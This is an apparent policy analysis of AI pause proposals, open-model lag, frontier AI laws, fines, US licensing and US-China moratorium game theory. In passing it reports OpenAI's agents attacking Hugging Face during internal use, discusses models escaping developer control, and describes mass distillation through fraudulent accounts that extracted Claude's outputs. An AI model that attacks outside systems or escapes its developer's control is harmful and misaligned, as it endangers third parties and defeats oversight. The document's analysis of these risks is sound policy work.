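Public tests may overstate open models' ability, because developers can tune a model to do well on them. Amazon also compared models on programming tasks from its own business, which it had kept out of Ergo's training data. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on one public programming test, but lost to it by 58.6 to 85.3 on Amazon's private test, where Ergo scored 65.4. Amazon has an interest in a test that its own model does well on, but that interest doesn't easily explain the closed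 models' large lead. But both open models beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April, so they were probably no more than about seven months behind on this test too.

All of these figures compare released models. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and open developers may also have better models in preparation.

### What the lag means for a pause

If closed developers stop for longer than open models lag behind them, they lose their lead, unless open developers slow down too. The latest general figure for that lag is three months. If closed developers stopped completely for a year and open developers kept up their speed, open models would catch up after three months and finish the year nine months ahead.

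Slowing down works better than stopping in this respect. Measure capability in months of progress at the closed developers' normal speed. Suppose closed developers slow to a fraction *s* of that speed and open developers move at a fraction *v* of it. The gap of *m* months then shrinks by *v* − *s* each month, so open models draw level after

*m* / (*v* − *s*) months.

If *v* is no greater than *s*, they never do. The table uses a lag of 3 months for general ability and 6.5 months for cyber.

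| Closed developers | Open developers | Level in general ability after | Level in cyber ability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Normal speed | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| Half speed | Normal speed | 6 months | 13 months |
| Stop | Half speed | 6 months | 13 months |
| Half speed | Three-quarter speed | 12 months | 26 months |
| Half speed | Half speed | Never | Never |

Anthropic's six-week delay would use up less than half of a three-month lead even if all of the company's research had stopped, which it did not. The larger proposals would use up much more. The milder common rule in Gan's model stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 30, which slows development to an average of 60% of normal speed. Open developers that kept to normal speed despite such a rule would close a three-month gap in seven and a half months.

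The lag also gives defenders time to prepare. According to AISI, people with access to the best closed models can use it to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download the same abilities without safeguards. If closed developers pause and open developers do not, the abilities that closed models already have will still become freely available just as soon as they would have without a pause. The pause delays only more dangerous abilities, and only until open developers can reach them by themselves.

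### Copying and the speed of the followers

The calculation depends heavily on *v*, the speed at which open developers would move if the leaders slowed. They may be quick partly because they are following the leaders. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which avoids some of the trial and error that went into the original. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It reported further industrial-scale copying in October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes Anthropic's countermeasures, which include stopping users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning.

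Copying makes *m* smaller. If it saves an open developer two months on a model that would otherwise be five months behind, *m* is three. Effective countermeasures against copying would bring *m* back to five, so closed developers could pause for longer and defenders would have more time. But copying also makes open developers depend on closed ones. If the closed developers paused, open developers would soon run out of better answers to learn from, and *v* would fall.

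Estimates of computing power also suggest that catching up with the leading models is easier than developing them first. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index less than six months after GPT-5's release. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, training it took about an eleventh of the computing power used for GPT-5. The saving could come from distillation, published research or Moonshot's own improvements. A developer trying to go beyond the frontier would have less to learn from others and might need far more chips.

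For these reasons, *m* months is probably the shortest time in which open models could catch up with closed ones, and overtaking them would take longer. But open developers would not necessarily stall altogether. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model that Amazon compared it with on the public programming test above, which would be surprising if Moonshot could only copy.

### Would publishing everything end the race?

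Openness makes it harder for closed developers to slow down alone. In Gan's model, however, labs would have no reason to race if they all published every capability finding immediately, so that they worked from one shared frontier.

In the ordinary version of the model, labs go too fast because of the contest for the prize and the hazard externality. With instant publication nobody can have a head start, which ends the contest. The externality disappears for a less obvious reason. When one of *N* labs does slightly less research, it slows the shared frontier by only one *N*th as much as if all of them had done so. The lab gets one *N*th of the reduction in hazard and also bears one *N*th of the cost of delay. If *V* is the hazard removed by a month's delay and *r* is the monthly discount rate, slowing down is worthwhile when

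*V*/*N* > *r*/*N*, or simply *V* > *r*.

A common rule would apply exactly the same test, so the labs would slow to the same pace as under that rule.

Gan presents this as an ideal and names three ways real releases fall short of it. The first is delay. A lab that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, which brings back some of the competition.

Private research is a more serious problem, because companies that publish weights still keep most of their findings to themselves. People who download a model can see what it does, but they learn much less about how it was made. Most developers don't publish their training data, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about Anthropic's research to avoid helping competitors.

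The third difficulty is foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model. The condition *V* > *r* doesn't depend on the number of labs, so adding a foreign lab that also published everything would not change the result. But a foreign lab that read everyone else's findings and kept its own private would match the leaders, then pass them with its first private discovery. The labs that published would have strengthened a rival whose findings they could not see, and would have good reason to stop publishing.

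Some of the model's other assumptions also favour openness. Progress depends on the labs' average research effort, so three labs that share everything advance no faster than one would alone. In practice, sharing would spare them from repeating each other's work and could speed all of them up. The model includes the danger of losing control but not the danger of people misusing what the labs publish. In the model, the prize remains after publication, although customers would have little reason to pay one lab much for something every lab could offer.

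Gan's result therefore explains well how secrecy intensifies a race, but it gives little support to current open-weight releases. These come late and leave out most of the findings, yet they give the public abilities that nobody can withdraw. Companies could keep some of the benefit of openness by telling each other how far they have progressed without revealing their methods, as OpenAI did when it published its perplexity scores.

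### How the law treats open models

The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its rules. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documents for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. A developer that publishes the weights and basic information about the model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare these documents, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

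The exemption ends if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The developer then has to test the model for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents, whatever the licence. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ and DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴, both below the threshold, while GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, well above it. Yet Kimi K2.5 was almost as capable as GPT-5. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but a limit based on computing power tends to miss developers that build capable models with less of it.

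Newer open models are closer to the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active parameter per token. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, so Meta would have crossed the threshold after training it on about 40 trillion tokens, which a large developer could do. Kitson presents the model's release as a way to benefit from the exemption. The model seems unlikely to qualify even if it is under the threshold, because the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that restrict commercial use.

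California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, makes no exception for open weights. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Training Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth as many calculations, so that model alone would not have brought its developer under the law. An earlier California bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Supporters of open models objected that nobody can shut down a downloaded copy, and legislators narrowed the duty to copies the developer controlled. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

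The US government has no special rules for publishing weights. Its voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models doesn't cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web. The government had not banned Chinese open models by October 2026, Zhou reports, and Uko explains in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (2026) that a ban on files anyone can download would be almost impossible to enforce. In November officials were considering a milder measure that would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use a Chinese model (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026).

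Such a rule could reduce the influence that China gains from open models, since businesses care about their reputations. It would not stop criminals, who can download the same files and have no reason to disclose that they use them. To prevent misuse of a dangerous open model, a government has to act before the developer publishes the weights. Only the Chinese government can do that for most of the leading open models.

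## Law as a way to bind every developer

A voluntary agreement does not bind a developer that refuses to join it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei arguing for binding rules because, even if Anthropic and most of its rivals are careful, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. A law can bind that company, but whether it changes the company's behaviour depends on how likely a breach is to be discovered and how severe the consequences would be.

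### What the EU, California and New York require

The European Union and California have laws in force for frontier developers, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the weights | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same as California |
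| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Power to take a model off the market | Yes, within the EU | None | None |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Not yet in force |

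The EU's law is the strictest of the three. Most leading developers show that they comply with it by following a code of practice, which commits them to producing a safety framework and a report on each model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A voluntary accord would not have bound Meta after it refused, but Meta still has to obey the Act and must show in some other way that it does. Models that were already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

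The EU has weakened a different part of the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to a postponement in May 2026. The postponement does not affect the duties of frontier developers.

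SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish documents and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks it sees in models it uses internally. It must not punish employees who report dangers, and it must not lie about whether it is following its own framework. But it can weaken that framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause.

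New York's legislature passed a much tougher bill in June 2025. It prohibited the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The amended version drops the prohibition and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

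Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains the reasoning behind disclosure laws. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created paperwork while missing the main risks. Disclosure would let the public watch the risks develop, and legislators could write stricter rules once they knew what to target. Amodei thinks it is now time to write those stricter rules.

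### Whether the fines are large enough

In the first payoff table, any penalty above 1 made care the better choice, on the assumption that a fast lab always had to pay it. In practice a developer may get away with a breach. If cutting corners brings in *G*, and the developer expects to pay a fine of *F* with probability *p*, cutting corners stops paying when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

A developer of Anthropic's size could skip required tests to release its next model a month early. The estimate of what Anthropic's six-week delay could cost was based on the assumption that a new generation of models comes with a rise in revenue of $5.2 billion a quarter, or about $1.7 billion a month. If half of that rise depends on the new model, and half of the resulting money goes to computing power for the extra customers, the early release is worth about $430 million. If the whole rise depends on the new model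 and computing takes the same share, it is worth about $870 million.

| Law | Largest fine | Needed to deter a gain of $430m | Needed to deter a gain of $870m |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $2.0bn | A 21% chance of paying it | A 43% chance of paying it |
| SB 53 | $1m per violation | About 430 violations, with every one punished | About 870 |
| RAISE Act | $1m, then $3m each | About 145 violations, with every one punished | About 290 |

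The state fines are far too small to matter. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The two laws may still affect behaviour through publicity and by helping developers learn about each other. That could be enough to keep everyone careful in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

The EU's maximum fine, calculated here as 3 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, looks adequate, but regulators seldom impose the maximum. The largest fine so far under the EU's data protection law, €1.2 billion for Meta in 2023, was a little over a quarter of what the law allowed. A proportionate fine on Anthropic would be about $550 million. The smaller gain would then be worthwhile unless the developer was nearly 80 percent sure of paying the fine, and the larger gain would be worthwhile even if the fine were certain. The gain may also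 exceed both figures, since a company that looks slow can lose far more in market value than in sales.

### Why a block deters more than a fine

A regulator that can keep a model off the market can take away the sales that developers rush to win. Suppose it blocks a developer's model for *k* months if it catches the developer releasing a month early, and the chance of catching it is *p*. Each month off the market costs the developer roughly what the month's head start brings in, so breaking the rule loses money on average when *p* × *k* is more than 1. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the block has to last longer than four months. The regulator does not need to know what a month is worth, and the penalty grows automatically as the industry does. If developers need permission before releasing a model, detection is hardly a problem, because nobody can sell a model to the public in secret.

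The European Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is a more serious threat than its fines, but a developer that defied the Commission would lose only its European sales.

If a regulator blocks a release by mistake, a court can't give the company back the months it lost, whereas it can order the regulator to refund a fine. A block on release also does nothing about models that cause harm while the company is using them internally, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. To prevent that, a regulator would need power over internal use and perhaps over training, where breaches are much easier to hide.

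### Blocking models without a licensing law

The US government has blocked models without a law designed for that purpose. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework, under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing or permit requirement. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order contained the parts of a workable system but should have made them mandatory. According to another article in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a statute, and the courts would probably stop any attempt.

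Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. In practice, the controls took Anthropic's two most powerful models off the market for everyone until 1 July.

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, wrote that the industry had been wondering whether the government was singling Anthropic out. The industry learned that it was not on 26 June, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and after telling the government who they were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

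Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, and makes the argument at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government now decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The argument does not come only from Trump's opponents. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June.

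It convincingly describes what happened that summer, but how the system works now is harder to judge because the administration has declined to publish the framework it reportedly finished in early August.

This secrecy limits how much the system can do about the race. A developer that doesn't know what standard its rivals must meet can't count on the government to hold them back. The June withdrawal also treated competitors unequally. For 19 days, rivals could court Anthropic's customers, and the prospect of losing customers this way makes companies unwilling to pause alone. A rule that applied to every model above a published threshold would have spared Anthropic much of that loss.

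Critics also fear that the government could abuse the system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it arbitrary and suggests that the government was continuing its feud with Anthropic over military use of Claude. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but notes that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. The James Madison Institute objects in principle to vetting models before release, because a government that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions, including over what a model may tell people.

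Clear legislation could answer most of these complaints. Conner proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Some companies might welcome that. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), the unpredictability of White House policy has left some in the industry longing for the kind of regulation Trump's predecessor favoured.

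### Whether federal law should override state laws

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 some Republicans sought a ten-year ban on states enforcing their AI laws, without setting any federal rules to replace them, and the Senate rejected this 99 to 1. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order can't cancel a state law, and states have continued to legislate, including Illinois, which has since passed its own frontier AI law, SB 315.

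Supporters of preemption argue that developers should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. The existing frontier laws add little of this burden, because California's and New York's are so similar that a developer can prepare mostly the same documents for both. The concern is reasonable for future laws, which may conflict.

The other danger is that a weak federal law would prevent anyone from setting a higher standard. Mowshowitz would let Congress override state rules on everyday matters such as deepfakes and content labels, but not on frontier safety. The leading proposals in Congress would do nearly the opposite. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in July. It would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois while leaving child-safety laws in place (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety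 first’ approach*). A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately would do the same.

By the end of November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. A federal minimum would bind all developers, including any that might otherwise choose a lenient state, and would let states such as California set a higher standard for companies that want to do business there. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every regulation.

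### Proposals before Congress

Three proposals show how widely opinions differ on when the government should be able to stop a developer.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who decides | What triggers a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | Release, internal use and training of frontier models, and how fast AI can improve AI | A qualified government agency | An unacceptable risk to the public, or capabilities that have outgrown the safeguards |
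| Anthropic's leaked bill | Release and use of dangerous models | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and its listed "precursors" | Congress, through the ban itself, with a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Any of the listed traits; development of advanced AI would also pause |

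Under the first three of Amodei's principles, companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, government agencies or licensed organisations would test the model, and embedded evaluators would check the company's safety practices. The fourth would extend Anthropic's 14-day wait to every company and lengthen it, perhaps to 60 to 90 days at first. The fifth would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

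In June, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft, which a regulator can ground until they pass its tests. The November version would also let the government stop training. Parekh describes this as close to a licence to train, and points out that the agency could refuse it even when no disaster was imminent.

Politico published a leaked draft of Anthropic's AI safety bill on 16 October, six weeks before Amodei's essay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. The danger justifying a suspension would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

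Hashim explains that this would be difficult because the judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or of independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer and its users, but Nathan Calvin notes that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

The draft also requires outside evaluators, who would have to tell the government about an imminent risk within 72 hours. But they could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. This would create a race to the bottom among evaluators, who are supposed to prevent one among developers. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by requiring evaluators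 to have a licence and meet set standards.

Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Cimino added that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz replies that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it.

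Anthropic has good reason to fear arbitrary government power, after the export controls and a supply chain designation that a court found unlawful. But the draft guards against such power by making every halt hard to obtain, including justified ones. The November principles guard against it better, by giving an agency wide power but requiring it to follow a defined procedure.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** in September 2026. The advantage of a ban over the other two proposals is that nobody has to decide how dangerous a particular system is, only whether it has a forbidden trait. The bill's effect therefore depends on which traits it lists. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. If so, companies would have to withdraw products that have caused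 little harm, which would make the bill very hard to pass. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement, is a priority for the next Congress. Amodei's waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement instead of forbidding it.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate on AI safety. Until Congress enacts a law, the state laws and the unpublished federal framework are likely to remain the only US rules made specifically for frontier developers.

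### Do rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Established companies sometimes support regulation because it burdens newcomers more than it burdens them. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, that is about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 4 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. Regulators may also come to depend on the companies they supervise for information and future jobs, a problem known as regulatory capture.

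Current laws mostly spare small companies. California and New York place their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and few start-ups can afford to train a frontier model anyway. Requiring a licence to train one would be a bigger obstacle, especially for a company trying to catch up with the leaders.

But companies can also want rules for a selfish reason unrelated to newcomers. As Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago, common rules relieve the pressure on every firm to sacrifice safety. The public can benefit from such rules too.

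A company's support is therefore weak evidence for or against a rule, and looking at what the rule would require is more useful. Critics of Anthropic's leaked bill complained more that it was easy on Anthropic than that it was hard on newcomers. Industry influence may be as likely to produce weak rules that nobody minds as strict ones that only large companies can afford.

### Can governments keep up?

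Amodei compares legislatures to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. The EU's AI Act supports the comparison. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained the power to fine frontier developers more than five years later. California took only about a year to introduce SB 53, pass it and bring it into force, but the law is modest.

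Legislators can make up for being slow by letting an agency update the details. Under Amodei's fourth principle, for example, an agency could extend the waiting period without returning to Congress. Anthropic's leaked bill would not have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the bill would also have overridden the state laws, only another act of Congress could have strengthened the rules.

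US agencies also tend to be slow. They usually have to publish a proposed rule, consider comments on it and defend the final version in court. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to grant this flexibility explicitly. Flexibility also brings back the fear of arbitrary decisions. A reasonable compromise would let an agency halt a model briefly on its own authority but require court approval to extend the halt.

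Regulators also know less than the companies they regulate. Amodei acknowledges the argument, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that this often makes regulation burdensome and ineffective. But governments can hire experts, and the British and US testing centres, AISI and CAISI, already measure how well frontier models can hack. Embedded evaluators would reduce the knowledge gap further, particularly if a law gave them a right to information that companies can now withhold.

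More expertise would not settle every case, because the science of measuring AI risk is immature. Lifland thinks disputed judgments about whether to block a model are unavoidable for now, but would still rather have a government make them than companies with a stake in the outcome.

Lawmakers can also write rules that take less judgment to enforce. Amodei considered setting the industry's pace either by limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research or by blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. According to Parekh, he now prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer. Lifland prefers the first. An inspector can count chips and check what they are running, but nobody can yet say with confidence how much safety a given level of capability requires. For now, a limit on research computing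 seems easier to enforce fairly, though it gives companies less reason to invest in safety.

### Would strict rules move development elsewhere?

Askell and colleagues warned that developers might leave a country that regulates strictly. A law can discourage this by applying to everyone who sells in a market, wherever they build their models. The EU Act works this way, so a developer that moved out of Europe would escape it only by also giving up its European customers. Some companies do hold products back, as Meta did in 2024 when it decided not to release some of its models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. For most developers, though, the US market would be much harder to give up, and moving abroad would require enough computing power there, which takes years to build.

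The objection is more serious when applied to developers that are already abroad. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the government's limits on new models could slow US innovation and help Chinese companies develop rival models and sell them in other countries. OpenAI complied but said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

Amodei proposes slowing China as well. Stanton reports that he would combine domestic regulation with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger measures against theft and distillation, and a ban on Chinese companies using foreign data centres remotely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that regulating US companies would itself slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced research to steal. This argument fits the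 evidence on distillation, but it applies only while Chinese developers are behind.

Whether a US law would be enough depends on how long a slowdown has to last. If a few extra months of safety work are enough, the United States could probably require them by law and stay ahead of China. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. If so, no US law could be enough unless China also held its developers back.

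## Coordination between states

A government can make all the developers in its country slow down together. No authority can do the same to both the United States and China, so each has to decide how far to restrain its own developers without knowing what the other will do. They are much like two labs choosing between care and speed, except that national security is at stake as well as profit.

### The security dilemma

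In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind, and both end up less safe even if neither wants a conflict. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending. AI meets the first condition because a model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them, and a foreign government can't easily tell which use the model's owner intends.

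In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a US lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The US government sees these steps as defensive. But Asia Times reported that in September Chinese state media and commentators had already said that the United States would tighten its controls, and that it wanted to discuss AI because it feared losing the race.

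In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country racing for superintelligence could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of its own AI. War becomes more likely partly because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. A state might also fear that a rival's AI will soon be able to find its nuclear submarines. Some experts think countermeasures would prevent this, but the fear alone could make a government quicker to strike.

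Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that either country would start a war to stop the other's AI programme, because both have nuclear weapons and policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The risk of war would grow if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

### The argument that China will not stop

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often argue that China would keep developing AI anyway, so a US slowdown would give up the lead without making anyone safer. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research organisation, warned that a one-sided ban on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In September 2026, Trump explained his reluctance to impose more safeguards by saying that the United States should stay ahead,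 according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Even Amodei, who wants slower progress, rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

This argument is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. The United States can slow down as much as its lead allows, and Chinese developers that learn from US models would probably slow down a little too. Stating the argument could also make it true, because Chinese leaders who believe the United States is racing for dominance have more reason to race.

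Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from technology companies, which benefit from light regulation. They compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. In the late 1950s, for example, many US politicians and air force officers warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful.

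Chinese officials talk about the danger of AI more readily than the Trump administration does. After the September summit, Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) contrasted Trump's repeated dismissal of threats to humanity with Xi Jinping's view that AI must develop under human control. China also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025 and had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries by July 2026. This diplomacy also wins China influence, so it is weak evidence that China would accept limits on itself.

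Chinese companies and researchers face the same tension as their US counterparts. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's main obstacle was the US ban on advanced chips, not money. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the 16 that promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. In March 2024, several leading Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a statement proposing "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

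### How close the two countries are

The best Chinese open models trail the best released closed models by only about three months in general ability and six to seven in hacking. China appears to be further behind in computing hardware. Bessent said that it is probably "many years behind" in chips, though he has an interest in saying that US controls work. A lead in chips would matter most if AI systems took over AI research, because the country with more chips could run more of these systems at once.

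The two countries may not be racing towards the same goal. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through the economy, with a target of 70 percent adoption in key areas by 2027. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

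China has since moved some way towards such controls. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts already public technology and access through websites and apps. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The proposal resembles selective control of a valuable industry more than the secrecy of a weapons programme.

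Some Chinese companies do aim to build superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to it, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. In the United States, a congressional commission recommended in 2024 building AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, but the government has also allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips. The evidence suggests that companies in both countries are racing, and that their governments encourage them but don't consistently treat AI as an arms race.

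### When states would prefer a moratorium

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often assume that each state would do better by racing, whatever the other did. Roussel and colleagues test this assumption with a model of two states, a leader and a laggard, which each choose to race or pause. The model assumes that if a racing state wins, its AI has a 15 percent chance of escaping control and ruining both states, while if a pausing state wins, its AI is completely safe.

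A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. With *W* = 1, the loser gets nothing. Both states get −*C* in a catastrophe, so a *C* of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

When both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With no lead the chance is 50 percent. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by *e*^(0.15/σ), or about 2.1 when σ is 0.2.

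Suppose the two states are level, *W* is 1 and *C* is 1.5. If both pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning from 50 to 68 percent but lowers its expected payoff to 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1.5), or about 0.42. The full results are below, with State A's payoff first.

| | State B pauses | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.17, 0.42 |
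| **State A races** | 0.42, 0.17 | 0.20, 0.20 |

This is an assurance game. Each state prefers to pause if it thinks the other is at least 30 percent likely to pause. If *C* were only 0.5, racing alone would yield 0.53, and the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

For states that are not level, let *L* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. With the same 15 percent risk and σ of 0.2, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues show that a state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

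*C* ≥ 3.52*WL* − 1,

and prefers to pause even while its rival races when

*C* ≥ 6.33*WL* − 1.

A laggard has a higher *L*, so it takes a greater fear of catastrophe to stop it. These are the stable outcomes when *W* is 1:

| Leader's chance of winning | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (level) | *C* below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | Never | Above 2.16 |
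| 60% | Below 1.11 | 1.11 to 1.53 | Never | Above 1.53 |
| 80% | Below 0.27 | Never | 0.27 to 1.81 | Above 1.81 |

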